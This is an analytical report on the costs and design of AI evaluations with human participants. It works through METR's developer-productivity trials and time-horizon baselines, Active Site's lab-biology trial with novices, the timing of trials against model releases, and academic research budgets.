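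| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | 3,160 people for eight weeks | £100,000 |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 people | £10,000 |

The first two would take up most or all of many research grants, so it makes sense that a government institute paid for them. But universities can afford some evaluations with more than a thousand participants. The medical trial was that large, and its estimated cost is lower than the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on automated agent tests.

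Smaller budgets are useful too. The University of Amsterdam offered €1,000 per project, with the platform fee already covered. That would pay for roughly 280 persuasion sessions at £3 each. By the formula above, a comparison of two equal groups could then detect an effect of about 5 points. A student could find out whether a newly released chatbot shifts political opinions, but not whether it is slightly more persuasive than last year's.

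Participant pay is only part of the cost. The 2026 persuasion study needed software that matched strangers within minutes, and engineers at AISI helped build it. The medical trial needed doctors to write the scenarios and agree on the right answers. A university group without such help may be unable to run a similar study even if it can pay the participants. Sharing the software and scenarios would help such a group more than a larger participant budget would.

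The participants in the medical trial would have cost about $14,000, compared with the $9,940 Artificial Analysis paid to run its index once with Claude Fable 5. The price of participants therefore can't explain why companies would release medical chatbots without a similar trial.

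## Paying skilled professionals: METR's experiments with software developers

Almost any adult can talk to a chatbot about politics, but few people can fix the code of a large software project, and those who can are able to earn good money elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced programmers $150 an hour to find out whether AI tools made them faster, more than twelve times the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends. When METR repeated the experiment at $50 an hour, many developers declined to take part or withheld some of their tasks, only partly because of the lower pay.

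### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They recorded their screens, reported their working time and submitted the finished code to the project's usual review.

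Earlier experiments had used simpler tasks. In one, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues consider such exercises unrepresentative of most programming, and AI models have probably seen many similar ones in training.

The result was the opposite on the developers' own work. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and allowing AI increased completion time by 19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce completion time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. A questionnaire would have cost almost nothing, but the developers' answers would have wrongly indicated a speedup.

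The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers knew their projects unusually well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

### What the trial cost

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, which they give as 29% of all the hours worked. That is enough to estimate what they paid the participants:

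143 / 0.29 ≈ 493 hours

493 × $150 ≈ $74,000

Counting by task gives nearly the same total: 246 tasks at an average of 2.0 hours each is 492 hours. Calls, interviews and list-making took each developer less than five more hours, which adds at most $12,000. Paying the participants therefore cost about $74,000 to $86,000, or around $5,000 per developer. This leaves out staff, software and payments to three developers whose work the researchers excluded, one of them for widespread cheating.

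Each task in METR's trial cost about $300, as much as 112 ten-minute conversations on Prolific. At that price, the trial could detect only large effects. Its confidence interval implies an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 25% or a speedup of about 20%. Detecting a 10% speedup would take roughly 1,070 tasks and cost $320,000.

The developers' forecasts made the trial more precise at very little cost. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

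log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + noise

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The raw times were 34% longer with AI, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimate to 19%. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is similar on the logarithmic scale, they removed about 36% of the noise variance. Getting the same precision without them would have taken another 138 tasks, at a cost of $41,000.

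Becker and colleagues paid developers by the hour and decided against a bonus for each finished task. A bonus might have made the developers work faster, but it could also have encouraged them to split up tasks or lower their standards.

### The second experiment

In August 2025, METR started again with newer AI tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. The 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks. If these also took two hours on average, paying the developers cost about $80,000. That is roughly what METR paid in the first trial, but for more than three times as many tasks. At the old rate, the same work would have cost about $240,000.

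| | First trial | Second experiment, returning developers | Second experiment, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. The change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce, even though the returning developers were only part of the original group. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this partly on conversations with developers and calls the experiment "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

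The larger sample didn't solve the problem, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were often missing. METR (2026) identifies three causes:

- More developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

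One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Time measurements also became less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

A study can miss much of the speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on three quarters of a developer's tasks and 50% on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is about 16%, but a developer who submits only the first kind will show a saving of 4%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It adds that this selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

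### The cost of working without AI

METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut, based on interviews and surveys. The experiment itself can't separate the two effects because pay fell just as AI agents were spreading. Randomly assigning developers to different pay rates would have helped.

A simple calculation supports METR's view, but it also suggests that the two causes reinforced each other. Suppose a task takes h hours with AI and k times as long without it, and the developer would have done it with AI anyway. With a coin flip, METR pays for h(1 + k)/2 hours on average, and the developer loses h(k − 1)/2 hours compared with using AI every time. If the developer values an hour at v, taking part is worthwhile only if the hourly pay is above

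v × (k − 1) / (k + 1)

In early 2025, developers expected AI to save 24% of their time. With that expectation, a developer who values an hour at $150 would have needed to be paid at least about $20 an hour. That minimum rises to $50 if the developer expects AI to halve the time, and to $123 for the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The cut to $50 would therefore have done little harm in early 2025, but later it would have excluded the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

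By this calculation, $150 an hour would have been enough for every task. It might not have been enough in practice, because the calculation counts only time, and some developers also disliked working without AI. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who feel this way might want more than an ordinary wage, and the extra amount will grow as AI tools improve. The persuasion studies didn't have this problem because people in their control groups lost nothing by chatting about cats or dogs.

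### Cheaper designs and what they leave out

METR lists six other ways to study productivity. The cost comparisons in the table are rough judgements, not METR's figures.

| Alternative | Likely cost compared with the trials | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | higher per hour, but fewer hours | ordinary work spread over weeks |
| Records of how developers already use AI | much lower | a comparison with the same work done without AI |
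| Questionnaires | lowest | measured time |
| The same fixed task for everyone | lower if a few hours per person are enough | developers' own projects, which they know well |
| Tests of AI agents on their own | much lower once the tasks exist | the effect of people and AI working together |
| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | higher, because it needs more developers | even more of the people who refuse to work without AI |

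The last option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but it needs a larger sample because a developer who is fast on one task tends to be fast on others. In the first trial, each developer completed about 15 tasks. If the correlation between one developer's tasks were 0.1, the correction described earlier would multiply the required number of tasks by about 2.4.

Records of existing use are cheap because developers create them anyway. When METR wrote its post, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. This measures how widely people use the tool, but not how much time it saves them.

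METR has since tried the questionnaire, in a survey dated May 2026 (METR, 2026). It asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning how useful the work is to the person, their team or their managers. The distinction matters if AI leads people to do quick tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. The survey also asked how much money respondents would want in return for giving up their AI tools. That comes close to asking what a study would have to pay them to work in the control condition, although the answers are hypothetical. Better questions can't remove the main weakness of relying on self-reports, since developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

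METR also tried a fixed task and avoided refusals by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. At $50 to $150 an hour, each participant's eight hours would cost $400 to $1,200.

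This design should remain practical as long as people are willing to use last year's model. However, it measures the gain from one model to the next, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also covers a single task, and a newer model's advantage could be much smaller on another task.

### Timing people on long tasks

METR also pays professionals for human baselines, which measure how people perform on the tasks it gives to AI. It needs them to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as in item response theory, using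 the human time as the task's difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with about 170 tasks. People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at them. At the two rates METR paid its developers, that time would cost between $126,000 and $379,000. Even the lower figure is more than the participants in the first developer trial cost. But METR can reuse the human times for each new model that AI companies release.

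Failed attempts make up much of the cost. Apart from a set of very short tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. If nearly all of the hours went into these longer tasks, each success took about 8.8 paid hours, including time spent on failed attempts, and cost $440 to $1,330. Some attempts may have failed because of the pay scheme rather than the difficulty of the tasks. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its figures on how reliably people succeed because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

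METR has far fewer measurements for long tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest. Getting three successful times for each of the other 26 would take at least 1,250 hours if half of the attempts failed and a failure took as long as a success. That would cost $62,000 to $187,000, assuming METR could find enough qualified people with whole days to spare.

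The shortage soon affected the results. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task collection had few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times for these were guesses, and that the model could already do nearly all of them. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

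In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR's update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, but their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring them would be expensive. At $150 an hour, for example, a single attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000. If half of the attempts failed, three successes would cost about $36,000 per task, or $1.8 million for 50 such tasks.

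The update also includes open-ended tasks, which skilled people have to score as well. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs and found none of them useful. An automatic scorer would have been cheaper, but it is hard to determine whether researchers would use a design by comparing it with a stored answer.

Using estimated human times affects the trend less than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size,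 the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. This uncertainty matters much more for judging whether a model can already do a full day's work than for measuring how fast AI is improving.

The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the results for the newest models depend most on those tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. Checking it would cost far less than timing more people.

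## A $1.9 million laboratory trial: Active Site's study of novices in biology

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to find out whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. Active Site had to provide the laboratory, whereas the developers in METR's study used their own computers and worked on their own projects. The trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, or about $12,400 each. The cost of one participant would pay for more than 4,600 ten-minute conversations on Prolific.

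The subject is sensitive because the same skills that serve medical research could help someone make a biological weapon. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial. But a model that can answer such questions may not be able to guide a beginner through weeks of practical work.

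### The trial and its result

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for four hours a day over 39 sessions, with safety training but no technical help. Three of the five tasks together represented the main stages of producing a virus, although the materials were low-risk. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

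Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. In an analysis they added later, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

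The result surprised most of the 77 people who had tried to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a paper by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of who would complete all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
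| all 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A cheaper test might have supported the forecasters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. This result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which used different tasks and people, but anyone who had seen only the computer study would probably have expected a clear benefit in the laboratory.

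### Too few people for so hard a task

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect. The tasks were much harder than they expected. For one core task, they had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed, but Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 18% did.

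By the formula given earlier, a trial with groups of this size can reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to about 23%. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, or roughly 490 more participants in total than the trial had. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but poor evidence about a moderate one.

A longer pilot might have been a good investment. If 20 people had tried the tasks for the full eight weeks, about four would have completed the task for which Active Site had planned on almost 12 successes. Paying them would have cost between $80,000 and $130,000 at the rates estimated below. Active Site could then have made the tasks easier or chosen a different main outcome. It would also have started the trial months later, with newer models.

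### Where the money went

The trial's participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, but Hong and colleagues don't give the amounts. For a similar eight-week study in 2026, Active Site's *Summer Humanities Fellow* advert offered $26.25 an hour plus $230 to $2,400. If the 2025 rates were the same, and given that people attended 37 sessions on average, the pay per participant was

37 × 4 hours × $26.25 + bonus ≈ $4,100 to $6,300

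Pay for 153 people comes to $630,000 to $960,000, between a third and a half of the budget. The rest had to cover staff, laboratory space, equipment and materials. The $12,400 per participant is an average that includes these fixed costs, so one more participant would have added perhaps half as much, plus materials. The 490 extra people needed to detect a doubling would still have cost $2 million to $3 million in pay alone.

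Three organizations gave grants for the trial: the Frontier Model Forum (an association of large AI companies), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

### Is a trial as cheap as a benchmark?

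Righetti argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because benchmarks are expensive to build too. He puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the o3 result, at $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, at $2.9 million.

The second figure may be too high for a single benchmark. It matches a grant of $2,946,250 that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended for FutureHouse, the developer of LAB-Bench. That grant was for "benchmarks" in the plural. Still, the same funder's other grants show that $1.9 million isn't unusual:

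| Project | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million | Righetti's estimate |
| data-science agent benchmark, University of Cambridge | $0.5 million | Open Philanthropy grant |
| software-engineering agent benchmark, Princeton University | $1.0 million | Open Philanthropy grant |
| benchmark of scientific research skills, Center for Open Science | $1.7 million | Open Philanthropy grant |
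| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | Righetti's figure |
| biology benchmarks, FutureHouse | $2.9 million | Open Philanthropy grant |

The comparison covers only the cost of the first result. Running a benchmark again costs little compared with building it, so the construction cost is spread over every model tested. At $2.9 million, LAB-Bench would cost less per model than the trial after testing two models, and the Virology Capabilities Test would cost less after testing only one.

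Righetti replies that benchmarks stop being useful over time. A low score on a biology test is reassuring, because a model that knows less than an expert probably can't replace one. Once models beat the experts, a high score doesn't show whether they are dangerous, and in Righetti's experience this happens within months on most benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test may have produced almost no results useful for ruling out danger, since o3 already outscored nearly all the experts in early 2025. On that view, the annual costs are similar.

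But the trial's reassurance is also temporary, because its finding applies to the models of mid-2025, and a null result for o3 is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2. The control group's result should stay useful for longer. Experts had disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work without AI, and the trial measured a rate that later groups can be compared with. The better argument for the trial is that it measured something the benchmarks couldn't, which would be true even if it had cost several times as much as they did.

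### Can a trial be repeated with a new model?

Righetti writes that most of the costs are fixed, and that once the participants are there, "adding another AI model for them to use is straightforward." A university researcher interviewed in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree. When reviewers ask how a different model would have done, the researcher has to recruit a new group, because a study with people is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun."

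Righetti is right while a trial is still running, if the question is what beginners can do with whatever AI is available. Active Site did this, giving the AI group GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The models cost very little. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, and if all 77 people had used that many, the bill would have been about $4,300 at Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens. But nobody can tell how much GPT-5 contributed, because the same people had been using other models for weeks.

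Measuring one model's effect requires a group that uses only that model. Adding a third group of 77 people would have cost about $320,000 to $480,000 in pay, plus materials and bench space. This would have been much cheaper than a second trial, because the task design, ethics approval and control group would have cost nothing extra.

The university researcher's objection applies in full once the trial has ended. The organizers can't call the old participants back, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory no longer count as novices. They could save half the pay by recruiting only a new AI group and comparing it with the internet group of 2025. But another expert interviewed warned that a similar group of people may perform differently six months later because they have become more used to language models. The new group's results would then reflect both the better model and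 the more practised users. That combined effect is what matters for some policy questions, but it doesn't isolate the difference between the models.

The estimate above makes it uncertain whether "most" costs are fixed. If participant pay was between a third and a half of the budget, and materials also grow with the number of people, the fixed part may have been only a little over half. Nearly all of the cost would be fixed when adding a model to a running trial, but far less of it would be when repeating the trial with new people.

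Reanalysing records from a finished trial can partly replace recruiting new participants. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how staff at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND reexamined the participants' saved conversations and notebooks. One core task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as ordering materials had chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had worked from a sound plan, often because the models had given bad advice. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

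Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had had a sound plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right despite poor advice may also have been better at lab work. The old conversations also can't show what someone would have asked next after a better answer. Still, rereading them costs a fraction of what a new trial would, and it gives a reason to expect that a new trial would have a different result.

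Active Site is working on a more formal version. MATS's *Active Site* page, which describes projects for trainee researchers, proposes combining data from several studies to predict how participants would have done with a different AI model. The trainee would then check the predictions against real outcomes that weren't used to make them. If the predictions are accurate, organizers could save new trials for the AI models whose effects are hardest to predict.

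### Staff as a barrier, and as a cost

Righetti considers talent the main barrier, "especially excellent ops", meaning people who can keep a complicated study running every day. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. They designed and tested the tasks, obtained ethics approval and recruited the participants before the eight weeks in the laboratory began. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) they also say that such studies take months to plan and are difficult to do well.

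Some of this is itself a cost. Active Site has advertised a research post on its uplift studies at $65,000 to $80,000 a year. Four people at the top of that range would cost $320,000 a year before benefits, about a sixth of the trial's budget. The senior people presumably earn more. But even doubling all four salaries would have added only about a sixth to the trial's cost, and a funder prepared to spend $1.9 million could probably have paid that too.

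So higher pay alone would probably not have produced many more trials, and Righetti's claim seems right in that sense. Hardly anyone had learned to run a large trial, because the earlier published studies of AI and hands-on laboratory work had been short or had at most ten participants. Funders can pay for people to learn, but learning takes a year or more, and the team then has to stay together until the next trial. Keeping four people employed for a year between trials would cost at least $260,000, which a grant for a single study wouldn't normally cover.

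Trials that don't need a laboratory may be easier to staff. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a publicly funded trial on computer security, which a different team ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. It had 157 participants, almost the same number as Active Site's trial.

Righetti's ranking of the barriers also depends on which group wants to run a trial. He compares Active Site's trial with benchmarks that already had large grants. A university group may well have an excellent laboratory manager but no chance of raising $1.9 million, nearly 50 times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It might also lack contacts at AI companies. The models in the trial ran without their usual safety filters, and staff at several of these companies helped with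 the design and operations.

### New models arrive faster than results

Righetti counts four frontier models that companies launched while the trial was running. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later, on February 18, 2026. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so a trial like this can't inform the decision to release unless the company waits for the results.

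Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks predict real ability. Several models could share one trial. If policymakers needed continuous evidence, organizers could run a trial that keeps adding participants as new models come out.

Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million. The cost should be lower now that the tasks are designed, but participant pay alone would still be $1.3 million to $1.9 million. Righetti thinks AI companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials.

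Even then the results would come late. For a model released just after one trial ended, they would take a year: four months until the next trial started, two months for it to run and, at the 2025 pace, six months for publication. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 in less than three months. Faster analysis would help most, because the time from the last session to publication was three times as long as the trial.

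Righetti accepts this delay only where a company can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers helps beginners too much, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for a model that people have already downloaded, and Righetti says the proposal doesn't cover such releases.

### The studies of 2026

Active Site promised to repeat its study, and its job adverts suggest that it has been running studies more than twice a year. It recruited for an eight-week term in the summer of 2026, with applications due by June 1, and for another in the autumn, with applications due by September 4. According to its advert for humanities graduates, summer participants were to work "with or without an AI" throughout, so this was the same kind of comparison as in 2025. Active Site could start again so soon, which supports Righetti's point about having a team in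 place.

The nonprofit has also moved on to longer studies and more skilled participants. In the spring, it advertised for a *Synthetic Biology Associate* with laboratory experience at $30 an hour, 25 hours a week for 16 weeks. Those wages come to $12,000 a person, about as much as the whole 2025 trial cost per participant. In the autumn, Active Site's advert for a *Molecular Biology Associate* offered the same hourly rate plus a $2,000 bonus, for terms of 12 or 16 weeks. Wages for 150 people on the spring terms would come to $1.8 million, excluding equipment and staff pay.

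As of early December 2026, Active Site doesn't appear to have published results from these studies or named their funders. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of repeating the original trial. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stays at 6.6%, a trial would need about 650 people per group to detect a rise to 11% in the AI group. A trial the size of the first one would probably miss that rise, and would be useful mainly for detecting a much larger one. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND suggests that such a large rise is somewhat more likely than the forecasters thought, at least on the task where bad advice had held people back.

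## Do budgets push the field toward automated benchmarks?

The cases so far suggest a simple account of AI evaluation as a whole: universities have little money, studies with live people are expensive, and so researchers run automated benchmarks instead. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A study with people costs more per useful result than an automated test.
2. Academic budgets are too small for many such studies.
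3. Researchers therefore run fewer of them.
4. What the field misses as a result matters.

Few AI evaluations involve people, even though automated ones can miss serious problems. There is little evidence that budgets are the main reason. Cost more clearly affects whom researchers recruit, what tasks they assign and how long those tasks last.

### Cost per useful result

A ten-minute conversation with a paid participant costs about $2.67, whereas τ-bench's simulated customer cost 23 cents per conversation in 2024. But long agent tasks can cost more than a conversation with a paid participant. A single PaperBench episode, for example, costs $475.

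The cost of a useful result depends largely on the question. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that controlled studies with people are too expensive and artificial for broad testing, and work better for specific hypotheses. Suppose a team wants to compare 20 models on 50 kinds of request, with 100 conversations for each combination. Those 100,000 conversations would cost $267,000 with people and about $14,000 with simulated users, at the earlier price of 14 cents each. But a team that wants to know whether a chatbot helps people recognize an illness needs only two groups. With 325 people in each group, paid $12 an hour for half an hour, the study would cost $5,200 including the usual academic fee. Exam questions couldn't replace this study, because models' exam scores predicted participants' results poorly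 in the Oxford trial of medical advice.

The two methods can also work together. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once an experiment with people has established that a particular model behavior affects users, researchers can test for that behavior automatically. If the experiment cost $50,000 and the resulting test covered 40 models, the experiment would add $1,250 per model. The saving lasts only as long as the behavior keeps affecting people in the same way, which researchers have to check with new participants from time to time.

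### How tight academic budgets are

The available surveys of academic budgets are mostly about computing. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. It found that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. A comparable survey of what academics pay participants is hard to find.

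A shortage of computing also makes automated tests of the newest models harder to run, so it doesn't push researchers toward every kind of benchmark. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), notes that academics have to pay for access to newer commercial models and can't obtain the models themselves. Grants are rarely set up to cover this access, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), although the NSF and the Department of Energy have begun to arrange it. A researcher who can't charge model calls to a grant may find it easier to pay 100 participants than to run an agent benchmark.

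One A100, a GPU for data centers, cost $19,000 at the time of the survey, about as much as paying participants for 7,100 ten-minute conversations. Four A100s cost about as much as METR paid the developers in its first trial. Some departments could therefore pay for studies with people if they gave those studies the same priority as equipment, although grant rules may not let them move the money.

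Larger studies are harder to fit into a research budget. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compares spending on computing research at 146 research-intensive American universities. The median was $6.1 million a year in states covered by EPSCoR, a federal program for states that have historically received less research funding, and $14.9 million elsewhere. The table compares these medians with costs from earlier sections.

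| Study | Cost | Share of $6.1 million | Share of $14.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford medical trial (participants only, estimated) | $14,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025 persuasion experiments (participants only, estimated) | $540,000 | 9% | 4% |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | $1.9 million | 31% | 13% |

The shares understate the pressure on individual professors, who control only a small part of their university's total. Even so, the medical trial would be a minor expense at most of these universities, while the laboratory trial would be a major one at nearly all of them. The gap between departments is also growing. In the most recent year of Allen and Taufer's data on PhD-granting computing departments, annual research spending hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles but grew by $17 million, to $45.5 million, at the 90th.

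Allen and Taufer consider time as scarce as money. The NSF funded 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26%. If every proposal has the same chance, a researcher now needs an average of 1/0.19 = 5.3 proposals to win a grant, up from 1/0.26 = 3.8. If each proposal takes four weeks to write, for example, a grant now takes 21 weeks of writing instead of 15. A $500,000 project may justify that effort, but a $10,000 trial won't, so the researcher has to find the money in an existing grant or a small internal fund. Small studies with human participants may therefore be harder to fund than their cost suggests.

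### How many evaluations involve people

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, collected all the evaluations of social and ethical risks they knew of up to October 2023. They sorted them into three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. Most were in the first layer, and the researchers called evaluations in the other two "rare".

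Studies with human participants also make up a small share of conference papers. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, found that 2% to 3% of papers a year at NeurIPS and 2% to 6% at ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, used crowd workers. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check 9,556 papers published at NeurIPS and another conference, AAAI, between 2021 and 2023, and found that 838 (8.8%) had collected new data from people. McKee's method also caught terms such as "user study" that the earlier search had missed, so the higher figure isn't evidence of growth.

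Even 8.8% overstates how often studies have people use an AI system, because McKee also counted papers that paid people only to label data. McKee gives the percentage of these papers that report ethics review, at each conference and overall. Together, those percentages imply that about 6% of NeurIPS papers and 12% of AAAI papers involved people.

But many of the 9,556 papers are about theory or training methods and have no reason to involve participants. A fairer count would cover only research about how people respond to AI. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) comes closer. It covers 25 language-model papers related to predicting people's reactions, only three of which included human interaction or role-play. It also covers nine studies in which researchers assigned an action to a system and recorded how people responded, but all nine came from research on robots or tutoring,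 not on language models. The exact share means little because this literature is small and specialized, and a later search found relevant studies that the first had missed.

### What automated tests miss

Ibrahim and colleagues criticize most current tests for looking at single answers, treating all users as alike, and measuring what a model writes instead of its effect on the reader. A companion chatbot could pass a safety check on every reply and still make someone emotionally dependent over several months. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with similar capability scores can behave quite differently toward users, so those scores don't reveal such effects either.

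Some of these errors are large. The models in the Oxford trial named conditions far better than the people who used them did. AI greatly helped novices with biology problems on a computer but did not clearly help them in the laboratory.

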